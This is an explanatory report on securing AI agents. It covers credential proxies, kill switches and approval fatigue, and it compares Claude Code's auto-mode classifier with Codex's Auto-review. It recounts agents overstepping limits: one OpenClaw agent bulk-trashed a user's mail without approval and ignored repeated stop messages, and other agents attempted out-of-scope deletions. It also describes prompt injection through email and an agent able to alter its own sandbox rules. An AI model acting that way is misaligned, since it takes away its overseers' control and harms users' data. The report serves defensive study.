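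Separate accounts give less protection if several agents share one OpenClaw installation. By default, OpenClaw lets any agent running outside a sandbox read and search every other agent's conversations, including those with other users. For example, a company might follow IMDA's advice and give one agent access to the calendar and another access to the code. If both run outside a sandbox on the same Gateway with the default settings, an attacker who takes over the calendar agent can read the coding agent's conversations. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend a separate Gateway for each group of people who trust one another, ideally under its own operating-system user or on its own machine.

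Steinberger similarly told companies to split agents and credentials between groups and to turn on sandboxing. He was replying to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. However, he complained that the researchers had switched off the safeguards and given the agents broad command-line access.

IMDA recommends tokens that cover a narrow task, expire quickly and stop working after use. OpenClaw, for example, can send coding work to a temporary cloud machine. That machine receives a credential for the job that lasts ten minutes, and it holds no permanent key to the model, GitHub or the cloud provider. The short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it doesn't stop an attacker who still controls the agent, because the agent can keep making requests with whatever access it has.

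IMDA wants companies to change longer-lasting credentials regularly, and also whenever the agent behaves strangely, someone discloses a vulnerability or a skill turns out to be malicious.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent can use a service that requires a credential without holding the credential itself. In credential injection, the agent sends its request with a placeholder to a proxy, a separate program that adds the real credential and forwards the request to the service. IMDA recommends credential injection even for accounts that only the agent uses.

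Docker's *Manage credentials*, part of the documentation for the company's agent sandboxes, describes one version. For the mail assistant, it would work like this:

1. The employee or an administrator stores the mail token on the host computer, outside the sandbox.
2. The agent asks the mail service for unread messages. Where the token should be, it has only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed".
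3. The proxy on the host checks whether the request is going to a service for which it has a credential.
4. If so, the proxy writes the real token into the request and forwards it. The agent receives the messages but never the token.

A malicious skill that searches the sandbox finds only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. However, Docker also has a setting that passes the real login token into the sandbox, which removes much of this protection.

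*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for healthcare. An audit of the agents had found credentials scattered through startup scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The new design keeps all credentials in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through that container but cannot copy the credentials. The container also limits how many requests the agent makes, where they go and how large they are.

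Experimental evidence is limited but encouraging. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one product, Corvic Security Vault, in the researchers' own account. The agent named the service to call and completed the call without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received no credential. The researchers sent only read requests to outside services. They concluded that risks such as excessive rights and unauthorised actions remained.

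Those risks remain because the proxy will also add the credential to a harmful request. If a hidden instruction in an email tells the assistant to delete every message from a customer, the proxy approves the request because it goes to the right mail service. Having the proxy add the credential stops an attacker from stealing it, but the attacker can still do anything the agent's account allows, so the company also has to limit that account's rights.

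Some companies already build products that keep credentials away from agents. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare as examples, though Infisical has a commercial interest in the approach. Nvidia says that agents in its OpenShell software never receive the key to the model. That assurance covers only traffic to the model, so a buyer would have to check separately how OpenShell handles the keys to mail or code.

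### Traffic rules, kill switches and logs

IMDA recommends sending all of an agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy that restricts which addresses it can reach, inspects or changes its requests, and limits their number. It considers a firewall with a simple list of allowed addresses too crude. A firewall that allows the mail service lets the agent both read and send messages, while a proxy can let it read messages but block it from sending them. The proxy also records every outside service the agent contacts.

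IMDA advises companies to keep the traffic rules, the logs and the kill switch, which stops the agent in an emergency, in a separate system that the agent cannot alter. Early versions of OpenClaw showed the need for this. Until an update in April, a manipulated agent with access to a certain administrative tool could change its own sandbox rules, according to an advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database.

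A kill switch in the agent's own settings has the same weakness. Shutting down the virtual machine from outside or cutting its network connection is safer. Withdrawing a permission may also fail to stop work already in progress. According to ClawBeat, one lesson of the Trail of Bits audit was that long-running agents have to recheck their permissions as they work, so that a withdrawal takes effect immediately.

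By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA tells users to move it to a permanent one. But if the agent can write to that folder, an attacker may be able to edit the log. A company that wants evidence after an attack should copy each entry to another machine as soon as it is written.

### Microsoft's and Singapore's guidance compared

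Microsoft published its guidance on 19 February, when companies were just starting to test OpenClaw. IMDA's case study, published almost three months later, drew on the experience of Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies such as Grab and Tencent. Their recommendations are mostly the same, but IMDA's go further on credentials and on keeping controls away from the agent.

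| | Microsoft, February 2026 | IMDA, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use OpenClaw | Probably not in most environments; otherwise only for isolated evaluation | Experiment with safeguards, but keep it out of mission-critical systems |
| Machine | A dedicated virtual machine or separate computer | A dedicated device or separate cloud machine, with more than basic isolation |
| Accounts | Accounts for the agent only, with few rights | The same, and several narrow agents instead of one powerful agent |
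| Credentials | Short-lived tokens and regular replacement | The same, plus injection so that the agent never holds the real credential |
| Outgoing traffic | Only to destinations the work requires | Through a proxy that inspects requests |
| Safety controls | Central logging and monitoring | Kill switch, traffic rules and logs in a system the agent cannot change |
| Recovery | Regular reinstallation, and a rebuild after strange behaviour | A clean rebuild, including connected storage and services where necessary |

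The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because IMDA consulted Microsoft and lists Microsoft's guidance as a reference. Microsoft also pairs each recommendation with products it sells, though a company can follow most of the recommendations with other tools. Neither document measures how much any control reduces successful attacks. The case for the controls rests mainly on how the attacks work and on a few small tests.

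### One mail assistant, two accounts

An assistant that sorts an employee's morning mail and drafts replies could run on the employee's laptop with the employee's full account. It could instead run on a separate virtual machine with its own account, which can only read and label messages and draft replies in a single mailbox for customer enquiries. In this second setup, a proxy holds the account's token and allows traffic only to the mail service and the model's provider.

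Now suppose that an attacker takes control of the assistant through a malicious skill.

| What the attacker wants | With the employee's full account | With the scoped account |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Everything in the employee's mailbox, including old messages | Messages in the customer mailbox |
| Sending messages | Can write to customers and colleagues as the employee | Can leave a false draft for someone to send |
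| Files | Everything the employee can open, on the laptop and in shared folders | Only the assistant's working files |
| Credentials | Browser sessions and keys stored on the laptop | A placeholder that doesn't work elsewhere |
| Other accounts | Can request a password reset and read the email that arrives | None, unless their reset messages go to the customer mailbox |
| A way to send data out | Any site the laptop can reach | The two permitted services |
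| Cleaning up | Replace every exposed credential and check every account | Close one account, rebuild one machine and check one mailbox |

The scoped assistant can still do damage. It might hide a complaint, or it might promise a refund in a draft that a hurried employee sends. The messages it reads still go to the model's provider. The setup also depends on the mail service because, as IMDA notes, applications differ in how finely they let users divide permissions. If one permission covers both drafting and sending, the proxy has to block requests to send.

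### The loss of usefulness

The drawback of these limits is that the scoped assistant can't look up a contract mentioned in a customer's complaint. Sophos doubted that even companies with deep AI and security experience could easily make OpenClaw safe "while still retaining any productivity value." Its security chief, Ross McKerchar, nevertheless advised companies to give staff a list of safe AI tools and a way to propose new ones.

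Steinberger, the developer, has acknowledged that some security changes removed features from ordinary users, mostly to counter threats that arise when many people share an agent and that most users never face.

In February, Microsoft said that for most companies the right decision "may be not to deploy it." By June it was promoting its Windows tools as a way to contain agents without limiting productivity. Those tools were still in early preview, and Microsoft gave no figures for how much work a contained agent could do.

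IMDA accepts that users have to trade some safety for helpfulness, but it wants them to make that choice deliberately instead of accepting the default settings. An agent could do low-risk work by itself and wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. The company can also add access one task at a time. For example, it might let the mail assistant read one folder of customer contracts, but not change them or open anything else. The assistant could then answer the complaint properly, but an attacker who took it over could also read those contracts.

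## Approval prompts and the automated reviewers replacing them

IMDA advises having a person approve anything irreversible, but this works only if that person reads the request. Coding agents usually request this approval through a prompt. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released software that answers most of these prompts for the user.

### How an approval prompt works

Suppose that a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", an instruction that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes from the company's log of its own agents' mistakes. A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of code. Some branches exist only on the developer's laptop, and others are on a server that colleagues share. With approval prompts on, the job might go like this:

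1. The model lists the branches and requests a command that would delete several of them from the server.
2. The program compares the command with its permission rules. A deny rule blocks the command, and an allow rule lets it run. If no rule applies, the program pauses the agent.
3. The program shows the developer the command and asks whether to run it.
4. The developer refuses, allows this one command, or allows all commands of this type for the rest of the session.
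5. The program runs the command or tells the model about the refusal, and the loop continues.

The number of prompts depends on the setting. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default, where it can edit the project's files and run routine commands without approval, and it prompts the user only when it needs to go beyond those limits.

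Both products also have a setting that skips nearly all checks, which Anthropic calls bypassPermissions and OpenAI calls Full Access. Anthropic tells people to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access. Many people use it outside one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has also switched approvals off.

A sandbox removes most of the interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Each of the other 720 would have stopped the work until someone answered. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and many jobs need the network.

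### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

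Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. In June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of Python rule among "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI. A company that requires approval prompts may have staff who rarely see one.

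The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that the way users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script can be three words long, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

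In a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 61% of those who said they closely reviewed most or all of the generated code also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). The study behind the survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as a session goes on, but leaves this for others to test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign of what the user will want in future.

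### How auto mode and Auto-review work

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a preview on 24 March 2026. A second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The user's and the company's rules still come first, and reading files or editing them inside the project folder usually needs no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

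The classifier looks at what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the company, mass deletion in cloud storage and unrequested changes to live systems. It would stop the agent from deleting the branches on the server, because the deletion is hard to undo and the developer's vague request may have referred only to the branches on the laptop.

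Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. It removes the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Another program scans those contents before the agent reads them. Because of these removals, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job by number, the classifier can't tell whose job it is.

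OpenAI's Auto-review followed in April. Codex stays in its sandbox, and Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond it, such as opening a blocked network connection or editing files outside the permitted folders. The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that considers the user's intent, the company's security policy and the likely damage. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused seven. The agent under review found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

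| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions, without their results | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its actions with their results |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer way | The agent gets the reason, and must find a safer way or ask the user |
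| When repeated refusals bring in a person | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, prompts return | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn stops |

Users can overrule some refusals. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse it if company policy forbids it. In Claude Code, the user can approve a blocked action from a list of recent refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their reviewers make mistakes and don't guarantee security.

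### Anthropic's test of people against the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence for replacing prompts is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

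Each tester therefore made one decision that counted. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
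| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had stopped every command that either the tired tester or the classifier rejected, it would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the swap at random. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would make up more of the testers still answering late in a session, which may explain part of the drop.

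Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The closest figure comes from the March account. In 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. A quick check flags anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check keeps the final rate low by reconsidering the flagged actions.

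The slower check also lets more real dangers through. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent at the company had tried to do more than its user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%, about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The sample is small, and these cases were probably harder to judge than the "clearly dangerous" commands in the August experiment.

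Even an 89% catch rate leaves a substantial risk over a long job. Suppose that an agent attempts five dangerous commands and that the reviewer's decisions are independent, so that catching one command doesn't change the odds of catching the next. The chance of catching all five is the catch rate raised to the fifth power:

- For the testers, 0.136⁵ is about 0.00005, so at least one command gets through more than 99.99% of the time.
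- For the classifier, 0.89⁵ is about 0.56, so at least one gets through about 44% of the time.

The decisions are unlikely to be independent. All five commands may come from the same vague instruction, and a classifier that misreads the user's consent once will probably misread it again. A careful developer might catch all five, while a hurried one might catch none. In the extreme case, where a reviewer catches either all five or none, the chance that at least one gets through is 86% with people and 11% with the classifier. Auto mode also goes back to prompting the user after three refusals in a row, so the classifier might never review the last two commands.

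At these catch rates, an average of 4.3 out of five commands get past people and about 0.6 get past the classifier, whether or not the catches are independent.

### Other tests of automated reviewers

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common such harm is overall.

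Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

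In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* and got much worse results. They gave 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and counted how many actions outside the permitted scope each reviewer approved. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, and the benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

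| | Approved out-of-scope actions, original request | Same actions, with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% |

These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only what its own agent attempted. The results also show how much a reviewer depends on the instructions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a short statement of what the agent could change, the reviewers approved far fewer of these actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. The researchers then reran every task with the statements included, and no agent attempted anything out of scope in 384 runs.

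A developer who knows whose files the request referred to has an advantage over any classifier, but only if the developer reads the approval prompt. It is easier for a company to write down the permitted scope before the agent starts. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so real instructions will be less complete and will probably help less.

### Whether a model should review another model

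Anthropic designed the August experiment, chose which results to publish and sells the product that performed better. It disclosed the counts and the 17% miss rate, which makes its claims easier to check, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the comparison with people.

Another objection is that a reviewing model may share the agent's errors. By default, Claude Code uses one Claude model to check another, and in Yang and colleagues' test Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. If the agent and the reviewer misunderstand a command in the same way, the review adds little. The August experiment can't settle whether this happens, because researchers supplied the dangerous commands. The 52 real cases are more relevant because Claude attempted those actions itself.

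Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer makes it harder for the agent to pass on its reasoning, but doesn't help if both models tend to miss the same problems. Yang and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers using the same procedure, and even the setting that best separated permitted from forbidden actions missed 29% of the forbidden ones. On those tasks, the missing instructions seem to have mattered more than the choice of reviewer. A company could still reduce the risk of shared errors by using fixed rules for its most dangerous actions, since a rule against deleting a production database doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

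People can also do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language and gave details such as the recipient or the price. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the task.

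In a second group, a model approved the safest actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that were out of scope. These participants answered fewer prompts but blocked only 53.9% of the out-of-scope actions. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked about 40%. Their rules were mostly "ask me", and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions when the assistant asked. The actions in this study, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, were unlike dangerous shell commands, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But the results suggest that people judge a few clear prompts better than a long series of technical ones.

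According to Claude Code's own figures, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests for single actions. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while most command prompts show a single line of code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because the button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and people may use it just to ask for a different design.

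It may therefore make sense to have people review the plan and the few actions that could do serious damage, and leave the rest to a classifier. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached a similar result with a mathematical model in which a reviewer tires, so sending them more actions could make the outcome less safe. The paper assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published to promote the feature, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval before the agent posts comments on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health has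 stopped auto mode from approving emails and Slack messages.

In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The case for auto mode is much stronger for staff who would otherwise turn the checks off.

### What administrators can control

A company can make these choices for its staff. In Claude Code, administrators can set the starting mode for everyone, turn auto mode off or forbid the mode that skips checks. They can also write deny rules, which block an action in every mode, and ask rules, which require a prompt for particular actions even in auto mode. For example, a company could let the classifier handle most commands but require a person to approve every change to its payment system. Administrators can also tell the classifier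 which code repositories and cloud services the company trusts, which should reduce false alarms.

Codex has similar controls. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't, so a company that wants to forbid full access has to use a requirement. Administrators can also require Auto-review, add their own policy to the reviewer's instructions, forbid particular commands, or stop the agent from reading files that contain passwords. OpenAI delivers requirements from the cloud on a best-effort basis, so a company that depends on them should also install them on its laptops.

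The two companies' products now start in different modes. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August but left it optional for Enterprise customers, to give administrators time to review the change. It has since extended the default to every plan, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on 12 November. However, sessions start in Manual mode for automated scripts and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

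OpenAI still sends Codex's approval requests to the user by default, and users of its desktop app must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. If a business keeps both vendors' defaults, a classifier will review Claude Code's actions and the business's own staff will review Codex's.

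## Executives who relaxed their own precautions

Approval prompts and written instructions failed even for people who knew the risks well. In early 2026, the chief executive of OpenAI and a director of alignment at Meta each described publicly how they came to trust an agent too soon.

### Altman's two hours

At a question-and-answer session with developers in late January, someone asked Sam Altman which failure of working agents people most underestimate, according to Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), an unofficial summary. Altman replied that he had been confident he would never let Codex act on his computer unsupervised, but about two hours later he gave it full access because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. He expected that other users were doing the same.

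Altman worried that agents are so convenient and fail so rarely that people will stop preparing for the failures, some of which may be catastrophic. They would slide into thinking "you know what, YOLO and hopefully it'll be okay." He also feared that people would get used to how models behave at one level of ability and keep trusting them as they became more capable. Security gaps could then go unnoticed for weeks or months. He said the necessary security infrastructure didn't exist yet and suggested building it as a startup idea.

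Stellar Moments reports that Altman never turned full access off, but he had changed his setup by early February, when he told the story again at a Cisco event. He said people had persuaded him that he "really shouldn't have it running like that," and that he now had two laptops "until I figure out how this is all going to work," according to an automatic transcript, Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*. He didn't say whether the agent's laptop held any of his ordinary accounts, and in the same answer he praised what an agent can do in a browser with all its user's sessions open.

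The rule he broke was his own. Neither account mentions an OpenAI policy against full access.

### Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems act as people intend. In posts dated 23 February 2026, which Willison reproduced, she described losing control of her own OpenClaw agent. Her posts and replies give this sequence:

1. For weeks, the agent worked on what Yue called her "toy inbox" of less important mail. It did well, and she came to trust it.
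2. She then pointed it at her real inbox, which was much larger. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."
3. The size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. By Yue's account, this lost her instruction.
4. The agent began clearing the inbox in bulk. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list.
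5. Yue was watching from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it three times to stop. It carried on.
6. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the processes by hand.

The stop messages may have failed because of their wording. PC Gamer reported that another X user told Yue that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. Yue had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but never the word alone. If the user was right, OpenClaw treated her messages as ordinary conversation. An emergency stop that depends on exact wording is easy to get wrong in a panic. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent. IMDA wants the kill switch in a separate system for the same reason.

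Accounts of the damage differ widely. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry congress that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reported that over 200 emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue's posts support none of these versions exactly. They include a later message, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, in which the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails".

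"Hundreds" is the best available figure, but it comes from the agent and combines archived and trashed messages. Archived mail still exists, and mail services usually let users recover trashed messages for a while. The posts don't give the number in each group or how many messages Yue lost for good. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox.

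The posts also don't show whether the inbox was personal. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reproduces the agent's apology with the word that identifies the inbox redacted. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* calls the mail personal but gives no source.

Meta's known order against OpenClaw covered only one executive's team and their regular work laptops, though several articles mentioned the incident alongside a supposed ban by the company. Yue ran her agent on a Mac mini, and there is no evidence that she belonged to that team or broke any company policy.

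### How compaction loses an instruction

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when a conversation approaches this limit, OpenClaw summarises the older turns and keeps the recent messages intact. An instruction from the start of a long job is among the older turns, so it remains available to the model only if the summary includes it. With a small inbox, the conversation may never get long enough to be summarised.

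Summaries of an agent's session tend to omit the limits on a task more often than the task itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that this summarizing, called compaction, dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In a separate test with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Scores on the tasks barely changed, so a company that checks only whether the agent finishes its work would probably not notice the missing rules.

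*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case much like Yue's. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent complied at first, but compaction then dropped the restriction and recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted 10 emails without approval. Across the paper's wider tests, compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

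These results make Yue's explanation plausible but don't prove it. She told another user that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. "That's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. TechCrunch suggested that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it, but this is weak evidence because her question had just repeated the rule.

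One remedy, which *Governance Decay* (2026) calls constraint pinning, is to extract the user's constraints and store them where the summary can't overwrite them. In tests, this preserved most of the constraints. The paper also describes an attack in which someone plants text that makes the summary more likely to omit a legitimate rule. Such text could arrive in an email.

After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into its long-term memory file, which is similar to pinning. Tom's Hardware notes that this file survives compaction. But memory systems also condense what they store, and they can drop a limit while keeping the action it applied to. For example, "delete old newsletters once Yue approves" might become "delete old newsletters". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

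A model may not follow a rule even when the summary preserves it word for word. Yue's instruction resembled an approval prompt, but no program held the agent's commands until she answered. Giving the agent mail access without permission to delete would have protected her messages whatever the summary left out.

### What a clean record can show

Altman and Yue both took an agent's success so far as evidence that it was safe to give it more access. Past success is some evidence of safety, but less than it feels like. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03, so 100 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, though this is slightly too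 high when there are few runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Yue didn't say how many times she ran the agent on the toy inbox. If she ran it once a day for three weeks, that would be 21 runs, too few to rule out a failure rate of 13%.

The calculation also assumes that the next run will be like the earlier ones, but Yue's run on her real inbox was not. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, even 10,000 clean runs on it would have shown nothing about how the agent behaved after compaction. She recognised this, writing that "Real inboxes hit different." A better test would have used a copy of the large inbox, or read-only access to the real one.

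The harm from a failure also changes with what the agent handles. A 1% chance of losing a newsletter may be acceptable when the same chance of losing a customer's contract is not, even though the agent's record is the same.

Altman's worry about rare failures is harder to test by experience. If 1,000 employees each run an agent 100 times and it fails once in 1,000 runs, the company should expect about 100 failures, but roughly 900 employees will never see one. An executive who tries the agent will most likely be among them and will honestly report that it works.

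Altman's decision has some justification. In Anthropic's later experiment, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so an inattentive user loses little protection by switching off the approval prompts. But full access in Codex also removes the sandbox, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

### Executives' access and example

An executive's agent can have wider access than most. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was building an agent to help him do his job. It was still in development but already getting him answers that he would normally have to go through layers of people to obtain. There is no known incident involving the agent, so this is an example of wide access rather than a lapse. An agent that can answer any question a chief executive might ask needs access to information that the company keeps from most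 of its staff, and anyone who could manipulate the agent might learn that information too.

Executives may also influence what their staff do. An employee who hears that the head of the company runs an agent without checks might reasonably conclude that the written policy is a formality. In an employee survey published in *Decision Sciences* in 2012, Qing Hu and colleagues found that staff had more favourable attitudes to complying with security policy where top managers took part in security initiatives. But the survey measured beliefs and intentions, not behaviour, and it predates AI agents by more than a decade.

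Two anecdotes do not establish that leaders' conduct changes how staff use agents. Nobody has published figures on agent use at OpenAI or Meta before and after these admissions. In Altman's case, the known influence was on him, since other people persuaded him to stop.

The admissions may have helped people outside the two companies. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March. Speakers discussed it on the main stage at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where Crawford used "accountability laundering" to describe companies that blame an algorithm when something goes wrong, whereas Yue had blamed herself. Other users replied to her posts with practical advice, such as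 using the exact stop command and keeping rules in a dedicated file.

She also received a lot of mockery, much of it about her job title. Employees who saw this might keep their own accidents quiet. Altman's story carries a different risk, because listeners could take it as permission to do the same. The version he told in February is more useful to staff because it includes the advice he received and the change he made.

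## Incidents with approved agents at Amazon and Meta

Amazon and Meta supplied the agents involved in three incidents between December 2025 and March 2026, whereas Altman and Yue chose their own agents and precautions. Most of the details come from anonymous employees and leaked documents, and the companies dispute some of them.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

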